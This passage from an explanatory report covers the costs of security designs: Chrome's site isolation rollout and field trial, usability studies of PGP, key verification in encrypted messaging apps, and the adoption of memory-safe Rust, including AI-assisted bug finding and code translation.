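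Chrome therefore isolates sites. A site consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com. This choice also requires fewer processes, but it leaves parts of one site exposed to each other, for instance on a university domain where students publish their own pages. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Spook.js, that read secrets in Chrome when the attacker's and victim's pages shared a site.

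Policy is usually the most troublesome part of isolation, but isolating by site required no new policy. The browser works out the boundary from the web address. Web standards already specified what may cross it, and programmers had been building pages under those rules for years. Other designs needed someone to supply the rules. The research browser Tahoma relied on a custom manifest for each web application, and other researchers proposed switching off risky JavaScript features unless a user-set policy marked them as safe for a given site.

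### Releasing it in stages

Google introduced site isolation first where problems would do the least damage. Chrome 56 used separate processes only for web content embedded in browser extension pages and extension content embedded in web pages. This protection was useful on its own because extensions have more privileges than ordinary pages, and it affected only about 1 percent of page loads. Chrome 63, released in December 2017, let company administrators choose important websites to isolate. This limited how many people any problem could affect, and these customers reported at least 24 problems.

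At every stage, volunteers could turn the feature on before others got it. Google then enabled it for a percentage of ordinary users and watched for slowdowns and crashes before expanding the rollout. Chrome 67 isolated all sites on desktops and laptops.

The general release led to about 20 reports of faults in the new code, none serious enough for Google to turn isolation off. Other programmers also had to make a few changes. Some pages resized a frame and then sent it a message, assuming that the new size would take effect before the message arrived. Once the page and the frame ran in separate processes, that order was no longer certain. Google published instructions for fixing such pages and left their owners to make the fixes. Developers of some extensions had to change how their extensions requested data from other sites.

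### The 2018 field trial

For two weeks starting October 1, 2018, Google compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users with and without site isolation. All used Windows desktops or laptops and had not opted out of sending usage statistics. The table gives the main results from Reis and colleagues. First paint is the time from the start of a page load until the first text or image appears. One percent of measurements exceed the 99th percentile. The percentage changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

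| Measure | Without isolation | With isolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | +43.5% |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | +50.6% |
| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | +12.6% |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| First paint, all page loads, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
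| First paint, back and forward only, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |

Isolation gave the heaviest users 50 percent more processes but increased their memory use by only about 9 percent, because it mostly divides existing work among more processes. For example, suppose a news page needs 100 MB for its text and pictures and 20 MB for each of three ads, and every process has a fixed overhead of 15 MB. The page needs 175 MB in one process and 220 MB in four, an increase of 26 percent, because the content stays the same and only the overhead quadruples.

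The trial fits this explanation. Median memory per renderer fell from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB because many of the new processes held only a small frame. The number of pages loaded did not differ significantly between the groups, so lighter browsing cannot explain the result. Total memory also includes parts of the browser that isolation does not duplicate. At the 99th percentile, dividing the extra 497 MB by the extra 17.7 processes gives about 28 MB per additional process. This figure is rough because the machines with the most processes may not be the ones using the most memory.

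Letting pages from the same site share a renderer process kept the number of processes down. At the 99th percentile, users had pages from about 42 different sites open at a time, so they needed at least that many renderers. Without any sharing, they would have needed up to 80. Laboratory tests of single pages did not measure this benefit. In one such test, isolation raised memory use by 89 percent on a gaming site that needed ten renderers, with nothing else open.

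Site isolation raised the share of page loads that switch to a different process from about 6 percent to 56 percent, but it slowed first paint by at most 2.25 percent. Without the spare process, the slowdown would have been 5.1 percent. Going back or forward slowed the most, by 28.3 percent, but this added only 50 milliseconds, and the slowdown would have been 40.7 percent without the spare process. Scrolling with a mouse was 1.3 percent slower to respond at the median and 8.6 percent slower at the 99th percentile.

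Few security measures have had their effect on usability measured this well, with a control group and people's everyday browsing. However, the results came from the team that built the feature, and they cover delays and memory use, not whether users were annoyed or how well the feature ran on computers with little memory. Turning isolation on also let Chrome remove compiler changes that had slowed JavaScript, so the measured delays may be small partly because JavaScript sped up again.

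### What the protection gained

Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let a page get around the same-origin policy and read another page's content. Site isolation defeats these attacks without a separate fix for each bug, as long as the pages come from different sites and Chrome protects the kind of data involved. Google received nine such reports in the six months before the release and two in the six months after. Isolation already made both of the later bugs harmless on desktops. Those numbers are small, and researchers may have moved on to more rewarding bugs. The 94 bugs are better evidence of what isolation protects against, although they don't show how often criminals used such bugs.

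With site isolation on, Chrome restored precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer, which it had taken from web programmers in its first response to Spectre. By December 2021, however, according to Kim and colleagues, all the major browsers allowed SharedArrayBuffer only for pages that send special headers, which stop the page from loading other sites' content without those sites' permission. Programmers who want the feature now have to configure their servers to send these headers and make sure that the sites whose content they embed permit it.

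Site isolation does not stop every attack. Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer because pages need them, and in the months after the release Google received 14 reports of ways to steal images or media. Site isolation also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. Some attacks related to Spectre cross that boundary, and stopping them requires changes to the operating system or the chip. Isolation also does not help a user who types a password into a phishing page. The new code had bugs too. In late 2019, PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* reported that Google had recently fixed ways to bypass isolation in several features, including payments.

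### Phones, and the other browsers in 2026

The same engineering saves less on a phone. Phones have less memory, and their operating systems close background processes to save it, so fewer processes are available for sharing. Chrome 77 brought isolation to Android in 2019, but only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory and only for sites that the user logs into. Chromium's design document still describes Android as isolating a subset of sites. Isolating only the sites that users log into protects the accounts where a theft would matter most, but it depends on Chrome recognizing that a user has logged in.

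Firefox has isolated sites on desktops since 2021. On Android, Mozilla (2026) explained on its user forum in August, isolation was still off in the standard version and only partial in Nightly, the test version. Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026) had announced protection against Spectre in January, with the same safeguards as on the desktop, but that release had only moved Android to the new architecture. Mozilla invited users of the standard version to try partial isolation, which covers only sites that Firefox treats as high-value. One volunteer with a mid-range phone complained that the browser had become much slower and used more battery. Mozilla had asked people to look out for these problems, though one complaint can't show how common or severe they are. Mozilla intends to make isolation the default eventually, but its *161.0 Firefox for Android Release* (2026), from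 November 24, does not announce that step.

Safari has gone without full site isolation the longest. It normally gives each tab its own process, even when two tabs show the same site, which is stricter than Chrome in that respect. But Kim and colleagues found that when a page opened a pop-up, Safari put the pop-up in the page's own process, whatever site it came from. Their test page opened a victim's Gmail inbox this way and read its contents. It also recovered a Google password that the password manager LastPass had filled in automatically. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page, and the attack worked on Macs, iPhones and iPads with default settings. Safari's coarse clock and several defenses in its JavaScript engine did not prevent it.

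Kim and colleagues reported their attack to Apple in September 2022, and Apple began a large reorganization of Safari's processes. The gap was still exploitable in 2024, when three of the same researchers, Kim, Genkin and Yarom, reported another attack to Apple. The attack in *SLAP* exploits a different kind of guess, in which newer Apple processors predict the memory address that a program will read next. In Safari, the researchers again got the attacker's page and the victim's into one process and recovered the contents of emails. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against Apple's restrictions on other companies' browser engines, argues that the restrictions made matters worse because no rival could bring site isolation to the iPhone.

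Apple's engineers are now doing the work that Google did in the 2010s. In June 2026 they were preparing to run the test suite for WebKit, Safari's engine, with a setting that simulates site isolation being on by default, according to Jenner (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`*. Site isolation was evidently not yet the default. WebKit (2026) announced Safari 27.0 in September with 844 fixes and many new features, but the announcement has no heading for site isolation.

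## Taking key management away from users, from PGP to encrypted messaging

HTTPS protects a message between a person's device and the mail or chat company, but the company can still read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the devices of the people communicating can decrypt the message. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), released in 1991, brought such encryption to email, but its users had to create, exchange, check and guard their own cryptographic keys, and few people outside technical circles adopted it. Messaging apps now give end-to-end encryption to billions of people who never handle a key. These people instead trust the service to match each key to the right person.

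### One encrypted message, step by step

Each PGP user has two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which locks messages, but only the owner has the private key, which unlocks them. RSA, the method PGP originally used, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose Ben's public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and his private key is 7. Ana wants to send him the number 4. She raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Ben raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who knows 33, 3 and 31 could work out the private key in this example, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the key follows from those factors. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are far harder to factor.

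Signing uses the keys in the reverse order, with the private key first. Ben signs the number 4 by raising it to the seventh power, dividing by 33 and taking the remainder, 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the third power, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which shows that the signer had Ben's private key.

The software did this arithmetic, but people had to do everything else. For Ana to send Ben one signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0, a version from the late 1990s, they had to complete these steps:

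1. Ana and Ben each install PGP, generate a pair of keys and choose a pass phrase to protect the private one.
2. Each publishes the public key, either by email or on a key server, a public directory where anyone can post a key under any name.
3. Ana finds Ben's public key and adds it to her collection.
4. She decides whether the key really belongs to Ben, for example by checking whether someone she trusts has signed it.
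5. She writes the message, signs it with her own private key and encrypts it with Ben's public key.
6. Ben recognizes the block of scrambled text as a message and decrypts it with his private key.
7. He gets Ana's public key, decides whether to trust it and checks her signature.
8. Both back up their private keys, remember their pass phrases and prepare a revocation certificate, a signed notice that a key is no longer valid.

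Some mistakes were permanent. If Ben deleted his only copy of the private key, he could never again read anything people had encrypted for him.

### PGP in the laboratory

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) is the best-known test of how people coped with these steps. Whitten and Tygar recruited 12 experienced email users, none of whom could describe how public key cryptography differs from symmetric cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. Participants had the manuals, and a researcher playing the colleagues answered their emails. One colleague had an older type of key, which added a compatibility problem.

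Four of the 12 participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that PGP had encrypted it invisibly. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it, and only two of the seven corrected the mistake in time. Another participant generated key pairs for the colleagues. Eight participants got the colleagues' public keys, five of them after some prompting, but only three of the eight wondered whether the keys were genuine.

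Sixteen years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail such as Gmail. In each of ten pairs of students, two friends sat in separate rooms and pretended that one was helping the other with taxes. One had to send a Social Security number, and the other had to reply with a code. Only one pair finished, and it took the full 45 minutes. It was also the only pair in which either person had studied public key cryptography.

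In seven pairs, including the successful one, the sender encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. One student emailed his private key and its password to his friend, which defeats the purpose of a private key. "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called," another participant said. The groups were too small to give a precise failure rate, but most participants in each study failed, even though they were educated and knew they were supposed to encrypt.

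### Whether the interface or the model was at fault

Whitten and Tygar blamed interface design. They argued that PGP 5.0 was attractive by the standards of ordinary software, but that security software needs stricter standards because users are busy with something else and one mistake can expose a secret permanently. Several participants could not tell the public key icon from the private key icon. Whitten and Tygar wanted to reduce PGP to a simpler model and teach that model better.

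Simson Garfinkel, another researcher in usable security, blamed the model itself, in which people have to find someone to certify that a key belongs to its owner. In 2005 he and Robert Miller tested an alternative called key continuity management. The mail program creates the user's keys, attaches the public one to outgoing messages, records each correspondent's key and warns the user if it changes. Because nobody certifies the keys, an impostor who makes contact first can go undetected.

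The laboratory results mostly support Garfinkel. Seven of 12 people in 1999 and someone in seven of ten pairs in 2015 encrypted with the wrong person's key, although the two programs looked quite different. Certification itself stopped few people, mostly because they skipped it. Of the eight who obtained their colleagues' keys in 1999, five never questioned them. None of the other three used PGP's own ratings of whether a key was genuine, and one made no progress in her last ten minutes because she did not know whether to trust the keys. More people failed at obtaining keys and choosing the right one, which Garfinkel's alternative also does for them. Poor design also contributed. The students gave Mailvelope an average of 34.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, and all of them kept switching between Gmail and Mailvelope's instructions.

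The two positions also overlap, since Whitten and Tygar expected most new users to trust every key they obtained and suggested hiding PGP's ratings of keys from them. But they still expected those users to understand and exchange keys.

### Which kind of automation helped

Software can handle the keys automatically and still let users see the encryption happen, or it can hide that step too. A second study from the same laboratory, *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, separates the two. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) built two versions of Private WebMail, an add-on for Gmail. In the automatic version, people clicked "Send encrypted". In the manual version, they clicked "Encrypt", saw the scrambled text and then clicked "Send". An earlier experiment had suggested that seeing the scrambled text helped people understand what was happening and avoid mistakes.

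Fifty-one people tried one version or the other. The automatic version scored 79.1 on the usability scale and the manual one 81.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similar shares, 85 and 83 percent, understood who could read their messages. The study was large enough to rule out a ten-point difference in usability, but Ruoti and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 774 people to detect a ten percent difference in understanding or mistakes.

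Both versions handled the keys automatically, so these results show that the extra click inconvenienced users little, not that automation made no difference. The gap between Mailvelope's 34.5 and Private WebMail's 80.0 suggests that key handling was the main difficulty. However, Private WebMail also had tutorials, and its users corresponded with a researcher, while Mailvelope's users depended on a friend who was equally confused. No experiment here compares manual and automatic key handling in otherwise identical programs.

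Private WebMail achieved its score by giving up some protection. In their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues group the original version with key escrow systems, in which a third party holds the keys, and describe these systems as less secure than PGP. Users of the add-on could also still send unencrypted email through Gmail. Participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in six of 306 tasks, and in three of those they had not started the add-on or had forgotten to restart it.

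### What messaging apps do instead

When Ben installs WhatsApp or Signal, the app generates his keys on the phone. The private keys stay there, and the app uploads the public ones to the service's directory, which lists them under his account. When Ana first writes to him, her app fetches his public keys and combines them with her private ones to compute a secret that only her app and Ben's can compute. Both apps use this secret to derive a new key for every message, and they delete the old keys, so someone who steals today's key cannot use it to read last month's messages. Ana and Ben only have to write their messages. Software handles keys in much the same way for HTTPS certificates and for passkeys, which replace passwords.

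Such an app always encrypts messages between two of its users, so they cannot send each other an unencrypted one by accident. This matters because, as Whitten and Tygar pointed out, someone who leaves a secret unprotected even for a moment cannot be sure that no attacker has read it.

They also wrote in 1999 that securing a communications channel might be automated, but deciding which files a user wants to share with whom could not. Messaging apps fit that prediction well because the only decision in a private chat is who should receive the message. Ana makes that decision when she picks Ben from her contacts, which she would have to do even without encryption. Chrome's engineers similarly relied on existing information when they used web addresses to decide what to isolate.

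### Encryption as the default

Apple's iMessage has had end-to-end encryption since 2011. WhatsApp made it the default for all of its roughly one billion users in 2016. Facebook Messenger added it that year too, but only as an option. Messenger regularly serves more than a billion people, and its owner, Meta, announced in December 2023 that encryption would become the default, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) of Nevada's Eighth Judicial District Court. The World Economic Forum's *Meta rolls out default end-to-end encryption for its 1 billion users* (2023) reported that the change would reach users over several months. But in April 2026 the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), a group that campaigns for encryption, still described it as under way, and in May the EFF was still waiting for encrypted group chats.

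Messages between iPhones and Android phones went without end-to-end encryption for much longer, because no single company controlled both ends. Apple and Google began encrypting messages between the two in RCS, the format replacing SMS text messages, on May 11, 2026, in a beta that is on by default, according to Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026). The companies used a shared mobile industry standard that builds on an open encryption protocol called MLS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *End‑to‑End Encrypted RCS Messaging Arrives Across iPhone and Android*.

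Klosowski (2026) notes in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* that RCS encryption works only if the phone carrier supports it. The same app can therefore contain both encrypted and unencrypted chats, with a lock icon to tell them apart. People may easily fail to notice when the lock is missing, much as they overlooked Chrome's "Not secure" label.

### Trusting the directory

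Ana's app relies on the directory to supply Ben's key. Whoever controls the service, whether its operator, a hacker or a government, could send her app a different key and keep the matching private one. They could then use it to decrypt her messages, encrypt them again with Ben's real key and pass them on. The chat would look normal to both Ana and Ben.

The apps let users detect this. Signal computes a 60-digit "safety number" from both people's public keys, and WhatsApp has a similar security code. If Ana's and Ben's phones show the same digits, nobody has substituted a key. They can scan a code from each other's screens when they meet, or compare the digits by phone or email.

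Few people complete this check without help. In 2017, Elham Vaziripour and colleagues studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Messenger and Viber. When the researchers warned them only of possible threats, an average of 14 percent found and completed the check. When the researchers also explained the check and its importance, 79 percent succeeded, but took about 11 minutes. People who have heard no warning presumably check even less often.

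People who do compare codes make mistakes. In *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017), participants compared their codes in WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Signal with an examiner's. They often accepted codes that did not match and rejected ones that did, especially when the examiner was elsewhere and they had to switch between two apps on one phone. Longer codes are harder for an attacker to imitate but also harder to compare. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) found, in an experiment with 162 people, that participants accepted false codes more often when the codes were longer.

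Safety numbers also change for innocent reasons, such as a new phone or a reinstalled app, so a warning about a changed number is nearly always a false alarm, like most certificate warnings in browsers.

### Letting software check the directory

Key transparency hands most of this checking to software. It uses hashes, short values that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that change if the data changes. A typical system works like this:

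1. The service hashes every entry in its directory, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, is left. It publishes the root.
2. When Ana's app requests Ben's key, the service sends the key together with the hashes that the app needs to recalculate the root. In a directory of a billion entries, about 30 hashes are enough. If the result differs from the published root, the key is not in the published directory.
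3. Ben's app looks up Ben's own entry from time to time and compares it with the key on his phone.
4. Independent auditors check that each new version of the directory keeps the old entries, so that the service can't insert a false key for an hour and then erase the evidence.

To deceive Ana, the service would have to list the false key where Ben's app can find it, or show Ana and Ben different directories. The second method fails if their apps or the auditors compare roots. WhatsApp announced its system in 2023, and the encrypted email company Proton has one too. *DKVE* (2026), a proposal for validating keys without a central directory, cites both.

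Users no longer have to compare digits, but key transparency detects a false key only after the service has listed it, possibly after Ana has already sent messages. Ben still has to understand the alert and work out whether his own new phone caused it. The service also writes the app that does the checking, so users have to trust it or the outside experts who inspect it.

### Backups, new phones and search

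A service that does not have the keys cannot restore them. If Ben loses his phone, he loses his messages unless he has another copy, just as a PGP user did. Messenger's users had long expected to find their old messages on any device, because Meta stored them. Meta therefore designed a system, described in its *Building end-to-end security* (2023), that keeps encrypted messages on its servers while the user controls the keys. The user needs a way to recover those keys on a new device, such as a PIN.

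Signal manages encryption keys for its users, but it still asks them to choose and remember a PIN, which lets them recover their contacts and settings, though not their messages. *I have no idea what they're trying to accomplish* (2021) surveyed 235 Signal users and found that 44 percent could not explain what the PIN was for. Those users mostly chose short numeric PINs.

Backups can also undo the protection. WhatsApp users could save chats to Google's or Apple's cloud storage, where the copies were not end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp added end-to-end encrypted backups in 2021 but made them optional. The default is less secure but more convenient, because users who turn on encryption and then lose the password or key lose the backup.

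Using several devices creates more work for the software. If each device has its own keys, Ana's app encrypts a message separately for Ben's phone and his laptop. The server also can't search messages it can't read, so the app has to search the ones stored on the device, and it misses any that aren't there.

### Costs to people outside the conversation

End-to-end encryption also stops the service from scanning messages for crimes, so it has drawbacks for people who neither take part in the conversation nor build the service. In the United States, online platforms report suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate* (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026), platforms reported seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and NCMEC's chief legal officer attributed the drop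 mainly to Messenger's switch to end-to-end encryption by default. The drop is good evidence that platforms detected less abuse, but it doesn't show whether abuse increased.

Some moderation continues. Either person in a chat can still report it and hand over the messages, and Meta can give the police metadata, such as who contacted whom. Meta's head of safety testified in Nevada that the company had developed ways to detect predatory behavior without scanning messages. But Meta does not use end-to-end encryption in Messenger Kids, its version for children.

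In July 2026 Nevada's Eighth Judicial District Court refused the state's request to stop Meta from using default encryption for minors on Messenger, because the law in question forbids deceiving consumers but does not forbid encryption. The court did find that Meta had probably misled the public about the risks to children, and it barred further false statements or omissions about safety.

### Instagram's withdrawal

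Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on May 8, 2026, explaining that very few people had turned it on. It had never been the default. The EFF replied that turning it on took four steps that few people knew about, and Sifaoui (2026) added in *Built to fail* that Meta had offered it only in some regions. The low uptake is therefore weak evidence about whether people wanted encrypted messages, which WhatsApp's users got without having to choose.

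Litigation may also have mattered. Raghavan and colleagues point out that Meta announced the decision in March, days before the end of a jury trial in New Mexico in which the state used Meta's encryption plans as evidence against it. In August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) required Meta to keep end-to-end encryption off Instagram for five years. The judge declined to ban encryption on Facebook, which few teenagers in the state use, and left it in place on WhatsApp. The judge found that the main danger came from algorithms that recommend children's accounts to adults, and WhatsApp does not recommend people to each other.

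## Moving the cost to programmers with memory-safe languages

Encryption cannot protect messages on a phone that an attacker has taken over. Attackers often get in through a memory-safety error, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Such errors account for up to 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). Programmers can prevent nearly all of these errors by writing in a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, and users notice little or no difference. But programmers who choose Rust have to learn new rules, and the owners of old C or C++ code have to rewrite it, protect it some other way or accept its flaws.

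### Reading past the end of a list

Suppose a C program keeps a list of four one-byte numbers at memory addresses 1000 to 1003, and a password starts at address 1004. To read item *i*, counting from zero, the program adds *i* to 1000 and reads the byte at that address. If the programmer forgot to check that *i* is less than 4, an attacker who asks for item 4 gets the first character of the password, and item 5 gives the second. Unlike Spectre, which gets around an existing check, this attack works because the check is missing. The hardware limit that Saltzer and Schroeder described doesn't prevent this read, because the list and the password belong to the same program.

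Writing past the end is usually worse, because an attacker may overwrite an address that determines which instructions the processor runs next. A related mistake is use after free, in which a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps the old address and uses it after something else has been stored there.

### Three ways to prevent it

The most direct remedy is a bounds check. Before each access, the program compares *i* with the length of the list and stops if *i* is too large. This takes a few processor instructions, and an attack crashes the program instead of stealing data. Bounds checks do not catch use-after-free errors.

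Java and Go combine bounds checks with garbage collection, so programmers don't free memory themselves. A collector periodically finds data that the program can no longer reach and frees it. This saves programmers work, but whoever runs the program needs more memory and processor time and sometimes has to put up with pauses. Most applications can tolerate this, but the core of an operating system often can't.

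Rust does most of its memory-safety checking before the program runs. Every piece of data has one owner, and the compiler adds code to free the data when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but no borrow may outlast the owner. At any given time, either several parts may borrow the data to read it, or a single part may borrow it to change it.

For example, suppose a programmer saves the address of the first item in a list, adds another item to the list and then reads from the saved address. If the list outgrew its space, the program moved it and freed the old space, so the saved address is no longer valid. A C++ compiler accepts this code, but the Rust compiler rejects it because the code changes the list while still holding a reference to one of its items.

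| Method | Errors prevented | Main cost | Cost bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks | Access past the end | Slightly slower programs | Whoever runs the program |
| Garbage collection with bounds checks | Access past the end, use after free | Memory, processor time, pauses | Whoever runs the program |
| Ownership rules with bounds checks | Access past the end, use after free | Learning the rules, reworking rejected code | Programmers |

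The ownership rules also reject some safe programs, as Sarnacki (2026) notes in *Memory Safety Absolutists*. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot verify, such as controlling hardware directly.

### Google's figures for Android

Google introduced Rust into Android as an alternative to C and C++. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over roughly the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time.

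Android contained about five million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison is rough because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code had 99 more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

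Google also found that Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, Google had to withdraw Rust changes after accepting them about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Vander Stoep concludes that Rust is now more efficient to develop in as well as safer.

That conclusion is less certain than the vulnerability figures. Google compared only changes by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it did not assign components to languages at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and keep C++ for tangled old ones, where any change is harder to review and more likely to break something. The first programmers to take up Rust may also have been unusually skilled. These differences could explain a 25 percent gap in review time,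 but are very unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap in flaws. To settle the productivity question, comparable teams would have to build the same components in both languages.

### Why it helps to change only new code

Google achieved this without rewriting Android, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and the number in older code falls as people find and fix them. A commenter in the online discussion *5 million Rust LOC* quotes a 2024 estimate by Google that new Android code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. That is equivalent to a steady decline of about a third each year.

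A hypothetical product has 1,500 memory-safety flaws. Each year its owner fixes a third of them, but new C++ code adds 500, so the total stays the same. If programmers write all new code in Rust without rewriting the old code, and the owner keeps fixing flaws at the same rate, the total falls quickly. The table is based on the assumption that the Rust code adds no such flaws.

| Years later | All new code in C++ | Half in Rust | All in Rust |
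|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,083 | 667 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 972 | 444 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 849 | 198 |

Rewriting the oldest code first would be a poor use of effort, because it has the fewest flaws left per line.

In this example, writing half the new code in Rust cuts the total by 43 percent in five years. Android's yearly count fell by more than 75 percent between 2019 and 2024, although Google added little Rust before 2023 and only about as much Rust as C++ in 2024. Rust therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Google also writes parts of Android in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and has added other defenses.

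AI has also made old code look less safe. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) mentions hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs in software that developers had already tested heavily with fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Over six months, Google's AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and its fuzzer found 37, with limited overlap. Some old code evidently seemed safe because nobody had searched it well enough. If owners fix these flaws promptly, the total will fall faster than the table shows, but attackers can search the same code.

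Linux has also kept its C code while accepting new parts in Rust. Android's Linux kernel gained its first production Rust driver with version 6.12. A Rust Foundation director told ReversingLabs, a security company, that rewriting an operating system from scratch would be a monumental task, and recommended introducing Rust in selected components.

### What programmers pay, and what unsafe code risks

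There are few good measurements of how long programmers take to learn Rust. Another expert quoted by ReversingLabs said that Rust's steeper learning curve can slow teams at first. Google may have seen the same effect. Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had become more experienced with the language. A small company without Google's training courses and experienced reviewers might wait longer for the benefit.

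About 4 percent of Android's five million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are in unsafe blocks. The compiler still applies most of its checks there, including the borrowing rules, as *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains, but the programmer has to guarantee that the few extra operations these blocks allow are safe. If those lines were as flawed as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found only one in all its Rust code. Some flaws may still be undiscovered, but unsafe Rust does not appear to be as dangerous as C.

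Safe code is not completely safe either, because it relies on the compiler and on unsafe code in Rust's standard library. Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory-safety bugs in that library with an AI vulnerability scanner (Bae, 2026, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*). Entirely safe code could trigger some of them. In a recurring pattern, unsafe library code assumed that a user's code would behave correctly.

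*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude found a compiler flaw that let a five-line program in safe Rust read freed memory. The flaw had gone unnoticed for more than seven years. About 178 similar issues were open in early December 2026. Most can be triggered only by odd code, and nobody has shown that they make ordinary Rust programs easy to attack. But they mean that Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on a large body of code that people are still correcting.

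Rust does little to prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has replaced basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports 44 security advisories for these tools, none of them for memory bugs.

### Adding checks to existing C++

The owner of a large C++ program can get part of the protection without changing languages. C++ programs usually use the lists in a standard library, and a hardened version of that library checks that a position is inside the list before each access. Programmers rebuild the program with the checks turned on and fix any crashes that result. In November 2024, Google reported that these checks slowed its services by 0.3 percent on average.

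The hardened library does not prevent use after free, and it cannot check code that bypasses it and uses memory addresses directly. Fil-C, a newer compiler for C and C++, covers both problems by combining a garbage collector with a record of what each address may reach. But *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) quotes estimates that programs compiled with it need one to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. A company might accept that for a small program that handles hostile files, but few would accept it for all the software on a phone.

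### Translating old code with AI

Rule-based tools have long been able to convert C into Rust that compiles, but they leave most of it unsafe because C code doesn't specify which part of a program owns each piece of memory. An AI model can try to infer this. In a test on 100 C projects, the best model completed 15 percent of the translations, or 37 percent when it could repair its errors (Larson, 2025, *Translating C to Rust*). In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had models translate 2,653 C programs, and repeated repairs raised the best model's success rate from 54 to 80 percent. Some kinds of vulnerability survived translation. The best performers in these tests, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, are now far behind the leading models.

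By 2026 companies were using AI for much larger conversions. AI agents translated the 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig leaves memory safety to the programmer much as C does. Botmonster Tech credits good tests with making such projects possible, since they show whether the new program still behaves like the old one. Developers of the Ladybird browser guided their AI agents through one component with hundreds of small prompts and frequent cleanup, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*. IFP, a think tank that wants public funding for such work, argues that human review now takes longer than the translation.

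Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, tentatively suggested that the industry's move to memory safety could take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI makes software development ten to a hundred times faster. Some problems would remain even then. For example, a JavaScript engine generates machine code as it runs, and the Rust compiler never checks that code. Owners may also be able to keep their C code and use AI to prove properties of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

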